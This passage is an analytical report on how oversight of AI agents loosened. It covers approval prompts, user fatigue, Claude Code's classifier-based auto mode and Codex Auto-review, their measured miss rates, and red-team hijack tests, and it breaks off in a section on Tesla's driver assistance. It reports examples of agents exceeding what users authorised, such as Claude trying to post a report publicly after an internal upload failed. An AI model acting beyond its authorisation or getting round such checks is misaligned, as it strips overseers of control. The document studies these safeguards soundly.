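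Agents still have to ask before making a payment, perhaps because a wrong payment costs a definite sum and someone will complain about it. The harm from an open session is harder to see. If an agent reads too much of an insurance account, no charge appears on a statement, and the user may never find out.

Much of the protection therefore depends on the model. A company can enforce a ban on saved passwords by denying the agent access to them, and it can enforce watch mode by checking the web address. But on an ordinary web page, the agent asks before a purchase or booking only if the model recognises that it should. Newer models may do this much better than the 94% figure from May 2025, but OpenAI gave no updated figure in August when it announced that users could step away.

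### From paying subscribers to workplaces

In January 2026 Google first offered auto browse to US subscribers to its paid AI Pro and Ultra plans. Pro subscribers could request up to 20 tasks a day, and Ultra subscribers up to 200. According to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes*, the feature went first to users outside businesses, with a control for administrators to follow.

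On 22 April Google extended auto browse to US users of Workspace, its suite of office software. *New ways to navigate the AI era with Google's enterprise platforms* (Still and Berschadski, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks it to create a sales record from a document. In August, *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026) announced it for Pro and Ultra subscribers with Android phones in the US. Subscribers to the same plans in India got it in October (Kanchwala, *Gemini In Google Chrome Now Live On Android In India*). On 3 December Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in both countries. *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) quotes a Google vice-president who had used it to fill in a school-lottery form of more than ten pages.

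These releases extended the agent to more people and devices without announcing new kinds of action. Even if the agent fails to ask at the same rate as before, the number of mistakes grows with the number of users. A mistake at work can also affect customers and colleagues who never chose to use an agent.

In August, a Google community manager wrote in *AI-powered workflows* (Rafa, 2026), a question-and-answer thread for administrators, that Gemini in Chrome had not reached the whole European Union mainly because of compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Markets Act. The manager also said that auto browse does not carry out administrative actions in the Google Admin console. This limit is sensible because organisations set the rules for auto browse in that console.

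### What Google told administrators

Google began sending Workspace administrators notices about Gemini in Chrome before the assistant could act on web pages. In September 2025 it told them that the assistant would be on by default unless they had already disabled it (Google, 2025). At launch, the Gemini app's security and privacy certifications, including those for US health data, did not apply to the version in Chrome. A hospital whose administrator missed the notice could therefore have had an uncertified assistant running in staff browsers. When the wider rollout began on 2 October, the assistant could read the tab a person was viewing and up to ten others they chose to share (Google, 2025).

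As the feature spread, it was still on unless administrators had turned it off. Google told them this again in *Gemini in Chrome expands to more countries and languages* (2026), dated 13 March, three days after the rollout had started.

In April and May Google added "skills", which are saved prompts that a user can run on any page with one click. Google's *Turn your AI prompts into one-click tools using skills in Chrome* (2026) told administrators that there was "no admin control for skills" and that everyone with Gemini in Chrome would have them by default. The notice is dated 6 May, 22 days after the rollout began. Skills are a modest addition, since users could already type the same prompts, but an administrator who had accepted an assistant that summarised pages could refuse skills only by turning off Gemini in Chrome altogether.

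Google handled auto browse more carefully. Still and Berschadski wrote that administrators could turn it on "via policy", so having the assistant on by default did not also switch on the agent. Google's help page for administrators, *Gemini in Chrome*, describes separate settings for auto browse, including lists of sites where it may or may not act. The page also includes a note that auto browse isn't available to managed users, which contradicts the April announcement. By contrast, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that dots were enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations.

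### Who decides what

The vendor makes the decisions that matter most for a browser agent's autonomy. Google and OpenAI decide which actions require confirmation, which ones the user must complete personally, whether the agent can use saved passwords, and what the default settings are. An administrator decides whether employees get the agent and, in Chrome, which sites it may use. Administrators can refuse only what the vendor has made optional.

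The user chooses the task, approves the sign-in and answers the confirmations. Dots give users a little more control. Users can write "Custom Rules" for what a dot does on its own, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a further check before the dot acts. Users can also choose whether a dot asks before opening each new site. OpenAI offers an "Always allow" setting but advises against it.

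Google tells users on its help page that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. That is reasonable when someone has read a confirmation request and clicked yes, but harder to justify when the agent should have asked and didn't, because Google designed the safeguard that failed and the user had no chance to refuse.

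## How Claude Code users gave up approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives users far more control over approvals than a browser agent does. It works on the developer's own computer, where it edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start programs, delete files or send data over the internet. Until August 2026, new sessions started by default in a manual mode, in which Claude Code asked for approval before most edits and commands. Users could reduce these requests at any time, and by that summer most had done so in some way.

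### What a "yes" covers

A permission prompt in Claude Code shows the command the agent will run if the user approves, with a short description of it. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. The user can answer yes or no, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands that begin with `npm test`. The last option saves an allow rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to every later session in the same project.

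Claude Code enforces these rules itself, so the model can't override them. But the rules only match the text of a command, with an asterisk standing for any words. The rule `git log *` lets the agent display a project's history, while `git *` lets it do anything that git, the program that tracks versions of code, can do, including publishing the code or discarding unsaved work.

| The user's choice | What then runs without a prompt | How long it lasts |
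|---|---|---|
| Yes | This command | Once |
| Yes to all file edits | Edits to files in the project | Until the session ends |
| "Don't ask again" for a command | Every command that fits the saved pattern | Until someone deletes the rule |
| Bypass mode | Nearly everything | The session, or every session if the user makes it the default |

Bypass mode skips nearly all prompts. A user can enter it by starting Claude Code with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option and must accept a warning. Claude Code records the acceptance and doesn't show the warning again. Anthropic tells people to use the mode only in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, where the agent can't damage the rest of the computer. A few commands, such as one that would delete the user's home folder, still bring up a prompt, but a recent version added a setting that removes those prompts too.

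### How one rule can permit almost any command

With some programs, you can tell almost nothing from the first word of a command about what it will do. Python, for example, is an interpreter, which means that it runs other programs. Suppose a developer is tired of approving small Python scripts and saves the rule `Bash(python *)`, which lets the agent run any command in the Bash shell that starts with "python". The agent can put a whole program after that word, and the program can delete a folder, upload a file or start other software. A rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, won't stop the program from deleting them, because Python can do so without `rm`. The only limits left are those of the user's own account and of a sandbox, a sealed-off area for the agent's work, if the developer has set one up.

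A user can also approve a single command without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. A user who approves this routine-looking command authorizes whatever code the script contains.

The security company UpGuard (2026) counted such rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories. Of these files, 14.5% allowed any Python program, 14.4% allowed any JavaScript program run with Node, and more than a fifth allowed any `rm` command. Only 1.1% had a rule forbidding anything. Developers normally keep these files private, so the sample may overrepresent careless developers, and UpGuard sells security products. But its figures are lower than those Anthropic later published about its users.

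People who build these agents write the same rules, probably not out of ignorance of what agents can do. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a "sizable minority" of the OpenAI staff using Codex had allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that launches another copy of Codex with approvals turned off.

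Users gave up approving each action partly because narrow rules are tedious to maintain. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes building templates with more than 80 narrow patterns and spending a week adjusting colons, spaces and wildcards. Approval prompts still kept appearing, often for chains of several commands. In April the developer, who had tried to grant limited authority, replaced the patterns with one broad permission that granted nearly all of it.

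### What Anthropic measured in February

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) was the first large study of how people's supervision of an agent changes with experience. For Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions and link them to the age of an account. They also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (individual requests by the model to use a tool) from the public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. They could examine each of these calls with its surrounding conversation but could not join the calls into sessions. A Claude model classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it themselves.

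Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

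The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people went back from holiday projects to more closely defined work. Logs from outside Anthropic show similarly long turns. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that developers agreed to share, about 69% of them from Claude Code. The 99.9th-percentile turn in those sessions lasted almost an hour.

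In the API sample, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may submit a disproportionate share of complex tasks. Most calls were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, the sample gives the most weight to agents that make many calls, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test or undo the result.

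Anthropic concluded from these patterns that experienced users were changing how they supervised the agent. Beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic called the gradual rise in automatic approval a "steady accumulation of trust" and advised policymakers against requiring a human to approve every action.

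### What the August figures added

Six months later, Anthropic published more data while explaining why it was making automated approval the default. Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting a job. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow rule by hand, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

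Many of the handwritten rules were extremely broad. According to Anthropic, 5% of users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had one that covered an interpreter such as Python or Node, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule gave the agent practically unlimited use of the shell, whereas if they cover only users who had written rules, nearly half of that group did.

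Anthropic now described manual approval as a habit, with many users clicking "reflexively". Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already named this problem approval fatigue, the point at which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". The idea long predates coding agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) traces it to research on phone apps and consent dialogs, which found that few people read or understood permission screens and that users accepted anything that looked like familiar boilerplate.

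Each of Anthropic's two explanations suited the argument it was making at the time. In February it argued that supervision doesn't require approving each action, and in August that a second model could approve actions better than most users. This is a reason to assess the explanations separately from the company's conclusions.

### Trust or fatigue

If users relax because the agent has earned their trust, we would expect them to grant it the most authority where they have seen it succeed or where a mistake would do little harm. We would also expect them to keep limits elsewhere, go on watching, and take permissions back after a bad experience. If they relax because they are tired of answering prompts, we would expect their attention to fall as they answer more prompts, whatever the agent's record, and expect them to prefer the permissions that remove the most prompts.

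The rise in interruptions is the best evidence that users combine trust with monitoring, and surveys offer some support for this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 32% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times. Most (77%) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. *Hedwig* (2026) argues that developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while. If so, some of the loosening is simply people finding the level of oversight that suits them.

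But people may interrupt an agent without guarding against dangerous actions. In Anthropic's February data, the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop Claude when it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 65% intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting can prevent wasted work, but it often comes too late to stop such a command, which may finish in less than a second.

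Users would interrupt somewhat more often even if they supervised no more closely than before. In manual mode, they can stop an unwanted action by answering no to the prompt, but once they turn the prompts off, they have to interrupt.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves around 99% of requests. The contrast with plans is suggestive, because the same users do push back when they have something readable to judge. But rejecting a plan is also the usual way to ask for changes, and people rarely want to reword a shell command.

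Better evidence comes from Anthropic's test of automated approval, in which paid testers reviewed commands by hand. They stopped about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working on other people's code, and developers might be more careful with their own. The testers could also have come to trust the agent after fifty harmless requests. Even so, a tester who was still reading should have noticed a plainly dangerous command.

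Surveys found a similar pattern. A third of the practitioners questioned by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring". Wu and colleagues found that 64% of their developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was nearly as high (61%) among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to examine requests less, and the survey found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Approving without close review was more common among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). These self-reports from volunteers can't establish causation, but they are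 hard to reconcile with the idea that people relax only where they have judged it safe.

The breadth of the saved rules also suggests that developers were tired of approving actions, or at least impatient. A developer who had come to trust an agent with running tests would save a rule for running tests, while one who just wanted to stop the interruptions would save a rule allowing all Python commands.

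Anthropic's published data don't fully explain why experienced users approve fewer actions by hand. The February study compares users at different stages, and those who persist for 750 sessions may have been more permissive from the start. Manual approval was the default, so almost any change new users made would reduce it. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It also published automatic approval and interruptions as separate curves, which don't show whether the people who turn off the prompts are the ones who keep watching. The figure for bypass mode doesn't distinguish sessions in a disposable virtual machine, where the mode is reasonable, from sessions on a laptop full of company files. To tell trust from fatigue, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time and see whether they tighten their settings after the agent makes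 a serious mistake.

Trust and fatigue probably both play a part, but in different decisions. Trust plausibly explains why users let an agent finish a familiar kind of job alone, while fatigue better explains how they answer the fortieth prompt of the afternoon. A saved rule has the same effect whichever reason the user had for saving it. Clicking "don't ask again" technically counts as an authorization point, but the user has usually considered only the one command that is holding up the work.

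Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't obviously solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Salerno and colleagues report that participants who could write standing rules mostly chose "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent was about to act. Their rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

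### Deployment overhang

Anthropic also concluded from its February study that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. One reason was that the longest runs had grown smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, which suggested that something other than capability was limiting them. Another was that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

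Anthropic also compared the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes, with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers measure different things. METR's is the time a person would need, and the model may need much less. It also comes from tests in which nobody interrupts the model and mistakes have no real consequences.

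Some of the overhang, the gap between what a model could do alone and what it does alone, consists of people checking its work, so the overhang does not show that users are too cautious. An agent that succeeds at five-hour tasks half the time also fails half the time, and users may reasonably want to see its work before the fifth hour. An agent that can finish a task may also exceed its authority while doing it.

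The concept is more useful as a warning about how quickly an agent's autonomy can rise. Where there is an overhang, the model doesn't have to improve, because someone only has to change a setting. Individual users had been making that change one rule at a time. In August 2026 Anthropic made it for everyone on its main subscription plans who hadn't chosen a different default.

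## When automated approval became the default for coding agents

In the new default, which Anthropic calls auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews Claude Code's proposed actions in place of the user. Anthropic released it on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers, who had to turn it on themselves. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented it as a safer alternative to bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks, but still recommended running auto mode in an isolated environment.

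OpenAI followed in late April with Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz and colleagues explain that until then, Codex users could choose only between frequent approval requests and Full Access, a mode without any.

In June Anthropic (2026) extended auto mode to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, again only if they opted in. All Claude Code users could select it from 10 July. On 7 August Anthropic announced that in a week's time new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. On 14 August, less than five months after the preview, Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the change had taken effect.

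Anthropic left Enterprise customers in manual mode at first, to give their administrators time, and promised to notify them before changing the default. It changed the default for Claude Code on 28 September and recorded this in one line among more than twenty in its changelog. Sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor, would start in auto mode "on every plan and provider" unless someone had configured another mode. Sessions still start in manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Administrators elsewhere can choose a different default or turn auto mode off.

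Most Claude apps began switching to automated approval by default in the last week of October, but only on the cheaper plans. According to *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Anthropic's guide to its agent for office work, Enterprise users of these apps still start in manual mode, except in the side panel of the Chrome browser. So if an Enterprise employee has never changed the settings, a classifier may approve shell commands in Claude Code while the employee still approves calendar changes by hand in the Claude app.

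### How the second model decides

Claude Code applies the user's own rules first. A rule can forbid a command, require the user's approval for it or, if the rule is narrow, allow it. Claude Code then allows most file reads and edits within the project folder. It sends most other actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, to the classifier. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

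The classifier sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary from it because the agent might argue persuasively for a bad step. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read because they could contain hidden instructions. A separate check scans these files and pages and warns the agent if something looks suspicious.

The classifier must judge both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it, and a general request doesn't count as authorization. In Anthropic's example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. Some actions stay blocked whatever the user says in the conversation, especially sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Anthropic describes one such case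 among its own staff, in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually receives the refusal and tries a safer way to do the job without involving the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Unattended runs have no user to ask. Anthropic originally ended them at that point, but now Claude keeps working without running the blocked action.

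Auto mode changes the reviewer and also encourages Claude to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions, so the user has fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding before Claude acts on it.

Codex relies more on its sandbox. The agent can read files, edit a designated folder and run commands inside the sandbox without approval, but it must ask before doing anything outside it. Auto-review sends those requests to a second Codex agent. This reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier, including the agent's visible messages and the results of earlier actions, though not its hidden reasoning. Codex interrupts the work after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can override a refusal for one retry, but the reviewer may still refuse.

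OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". That is accurate about permissions, since the agent can only ask for what it could ask for before. But its autonomy still increases, because a person no longer checks the requests.

### What the companies measured

OpenAI published a snapshot of how its own staff use Codex, which it describes as illustrative. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so three actions reached a person. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In artificial test cases where an agent overreached, Auto-review refused the action 90.3% of the time.

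Anthropic had a more direct comparison with people. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.)

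The testers stopped 143 of these 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers' rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed level. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. If both had reviewed every command, 110 would still have got through, compared with 116 for auto mode alone.

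The testers' lack of a stake in the code is unlikely to fully explain a difference this large. But the planted commands were plainly dangerous, which probably made them easier for a classifier to catch than the actions that cause trouble in practice, whose danger often depends on what the user meant.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Another model graded how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These figures are useful because they come from real work, but auto mode was optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have been more experienced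 or had different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Anthropic didn't publish how often sessions in each mode were flagged, and if auto mode sessions were flagged 2.6 times as often, serious harm would have been equally common in both modes across all sessions.

Two outside organisations tested auto mode with deliberate attacks. After a first round by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and the share of Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. Most of that resistance comes from the models themselves, since such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode. In the same evaluation, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review, although OpenAI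 has since released a newer version.

When auto mode launched, the developer Simon Willison objected that he was "unconvinced" by AI-based protection against hidden instructions because it is non-deterministic, so the same input may not always get the same answer. A sandbox without network access blocks every upload, whereas a classifier blocks only those it recognises. Trębacz and colleagues accept that their own system has this limit and warn against treating the system as a guarantee.

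### A feature for people who skipped prompts

Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode was more cautious. Anthropic had tested the first version on 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded what an employee had authorized, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

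The 17% miss rate was partly the result of a choice to spare users needless interruptions. The first version started with a quick yes-or-no check that blocked any action it was unsure about. This check missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Anthropic therefore sent everything the check blocked to a slower review, which cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%.

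Anthropic wrote at the time that whether 17% was acceptable depended on what auto mode replaced. It considered auto mode a substantial improvement for someone in bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. Auto mode was meant for people who skipped prompts, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. Anthropic has since improved the classifier, but it gave no newer figure for real overreaching actions when it changed the default in August.

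The August change applied automatically only to people who had never set a default, whose sessions had been starting in manual mode. Anthropic had built the feature for people who used bypass mode, but those who had made bypass their default kept it. Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

Auto mode is probably an improvement for many developers. They had saved rules broad enough to permit almost any command, and because auto mode suspends those rules, it now reviews commands that used to run unchecked. Developers who kept their rules narrow and read every prompt may have lost some protection. Anthropic hasn't estimated how many of them there are. They can switch back, but they have to notice the change first.

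### How many more dangerous attempts would cancel the gain

Automated approval lets agents do more, so missing a smaller share of dangerous commands doesn't guarantee missing fewer in total. The testers missed 910 dangerous commands, about 7.8 times as many as the 116 that auto mode missed. If agents attempted 7.8 times as many dangerous commands in auto mode, about as many would get through as under manual approval.

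This assumes that both catch rates hold in real work and don't change as the number of attempts grows. It also assumes that every dangerous command goes to a reviewer in both modes, that the missed commands are equally harmful, and that a blocked agent doesn't then try something just as dangerous. The answer depends most on how careful the person is. The table gives the break-even multiple for different reviewers, first with the 11% miss rate from the tester study and then with the 17% from Anthropic's earlier test. The second column of multiples is only a rough guide, because Anthropic didn't measure how people do on those harder cases.

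| Dangerous commands the person stops | Break-even if auto mode misses 11% | Break-even if auto mode misses 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 8.6 times | 5.6 times |
| 13.6% (average tester) | 7.8 times | 5.1 times |
| 50% | 4.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 80% | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 0.9 times | 0.6 times |

A multiple below one means that auto mode lets more through even if agents attempt nothing extra.

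Anthropic reports that at Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. If dangerous attempts rose by the same proportion, auto mode would miss 145 commands, compared with the 910 that average reviewers missed before the increase. A reviewer who stops 90% of the original attempts would have missed 105.

But output could grow much more than that. Nuro, a self-driving company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, when it would be impractical to have someone stay up to approve their commands. If a firm ran ten times as many agents as before, and they attempted dangerous commands at the same rate, 1,160 dangerous commands would get through instead of 910, even though each agent had a better reviewer.

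### Whether the August change was an authorization point

There is a good case that making automated approval the default was an explicit decision. Anthropic directly considered the question of autonomy, gave a week's notice, and published its evidence, having already published the less favourable early results. Claude Code shows a notice in the first session that starts in auto mode by default. Users can return a session to manual mode with one keyboard shortcut, and can make that change permanent. Anthropic can also disable auto mode from its own servers.

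The company has also reversed part of the change. On 29 September it made auto mode the starting mode for some sessions that scripts launch without a person present, and on 16 October it returned them to manual mode.

Anthropic set the standard, ran or commissioned the tests and made the decision, and it has a commercial interest in agents that customers can leave running for hours. The standard required auto mode to be at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That comparison is reasonable if the aim is to improve on current practice, but it doesn't establish how much harm would be too much. Anthropic also designed the prompts that users had stopped reading, and the standard becomes easier to meet as users pay less attention.

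Two Anthropic employees told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic's staff are specialists who can ask the people who built it, while the October change reached people who may never have seen a shell command.

Anthropic has also changed what auto mode permits since people began using it. In September it removed its Chrome extension's check on each website for actions the classifier had already approved, and described the change in the changelog as fixing an error message. Since 9 November, add-ons that Claude writes to change how Claude Code behaves have turned on in auto mode without user approval, even under certain administrator restrictions on the sandbox. Other changes have made the mode stricter. For example, Claude Code now asks the user the first time Claude tries to read a file outside the project folder.

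In the Claude apps, auto mode changed the meaning of the existing "Needs approval" setting. Users may have chosen it for a tool when it meant that they had to approve the tool's use themselves. In auto mode, the tool runs unless the automated check flags it. Anthropic is gradually introducing an "Always ask" setting for people who want to decide themselves.

I would count the August change as an authorization point, because Anthropic had relevant evidence and could have decided against it. But Anthropic was deciding about its own product. Outside the company, only administrators could refuse the change on behalf of other people, and each could do so only for a single organisation.

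### Should the law require approval of every action?

In February, Anthropic advised policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes. It argued that such rules would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that what matters is whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

The tester study, which came later, strengthens this argument. People who are legally required to click "approve" can still do so without reading the command. The testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue isn't the whole problem. Requiring an average tester's approval on top of auto mode would have stopped six of auto mode's 116 misses. Trębacz and colleagues add that frequent requests drive people to Full Access or to very broad rules, so a strict requirement could leave users with less protection if they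 found ways around it.

But these results concern one kind of approval, where someone with no stake in a project reviews a single shell command. People may do much better when they understand the consequences, as with a payment or a message to a client. Claude Code users already push back far more on plans than on commands. A law could require approval for a short list of consequential actions and leave the rest to software.

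Anthropic's products already work somewhat like this. Cowork must get explicit permission before permanently deleting a file, and Claude Code always shows a prompt for tools whose makers have marked them as needing the user's answer. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

When a person approves a bad command, it is also clear who is responsible. When the classifier approves one, the user never sees it, and Anthropic had warned that the check "can miss risky actions". A law that allowed automated approval would have to specify who is responsible for those misses. It could also require an independent body to measure how often the automated reviewer fails, using cases the vendor hasn't seen, and to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model. Apollo kept some of its attacks from Anthropic for this reason, though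 it was working with the company on a two-week pilot and could not delay the release.

The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's objection to a rule covering every action, but it gives little reason to oppose a rule covering a few. Lawmakers may not have long to decide which actions to cover. In April, Trębacz and colleagues set out the aim of trusting agents with the same permissions as employees. They did so under the heading "Oversight in the Far Future", but added in a footnote that "far future" might mean late 2026.

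## Tesla's driver assistance in the United States

Driver assistance software steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. The software turns and changes lanes without the driver's prior approval, so the driver has to notice a mistake as it happens and correct it, often within seconds. This is harder than approving a coding agent's commands one at a time. Tesla has repeatedly expanded what its software does through over-the-air updates, which send new software to cars after they are sold. It has also used these updates to relax the checks on whether the driver is watching.

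### Who is driving at each level

Engineers and regulators classify driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards organisation.

| Level | What the software does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or intervenes briefly | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive, with some help |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervise constantly |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Take over when the car asks |
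| 4 | Drives in certain conditions, and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The most important legal distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic laws, according to *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. At Level 3 and above, the software drives while it is switched on, and the person may look away. Some states' permit rules apply only at these levels.

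A car's level depends on the role its maker gives the person, so a better driving model doesn't by itself raise the level. Tesla classes Full Self-Driving (FSD), its most advanced system for private cars, as Level 2. Tesla's release notes from May 2026, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6*, describe a single model for FSD, the robotaxis and a feature that moves a parked car to its owner. *FSD 15 ist da* (Schock, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the same of the version that reached the first customers in November. The owner of a private Tesla must watch the road while this software drives, but a robotaxi running it may have nobody at the wheel.

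### Release first, investigation afterwards

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA writes the standards and can investigate a vehicle, but it doesn't approve each model before sale. Tesla doesn't need federal approval to send new driving software to its customers' cars either. If a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, the maker must recall the vehicles, and it can carry out a recall for a software defect by sending an update.

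Self-certification extends even to the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, which Tesla certified itself. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind the certification the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). It is also examining how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to such a car.

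This system allows quick repairs. In 2025, NHTSA understood that Tesla had already addressed the problem at an intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where several Teslas had run a red light. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the agency closed an investigation of that feature in April 2026 after Tesla updated the software. But the regulator may not know which software cars are running. In NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), investigators of crashes in glare and other poor visibility wrote that they had no information on when Tesla had released a relevant update, or to which vehicles.

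### From highways to city streets

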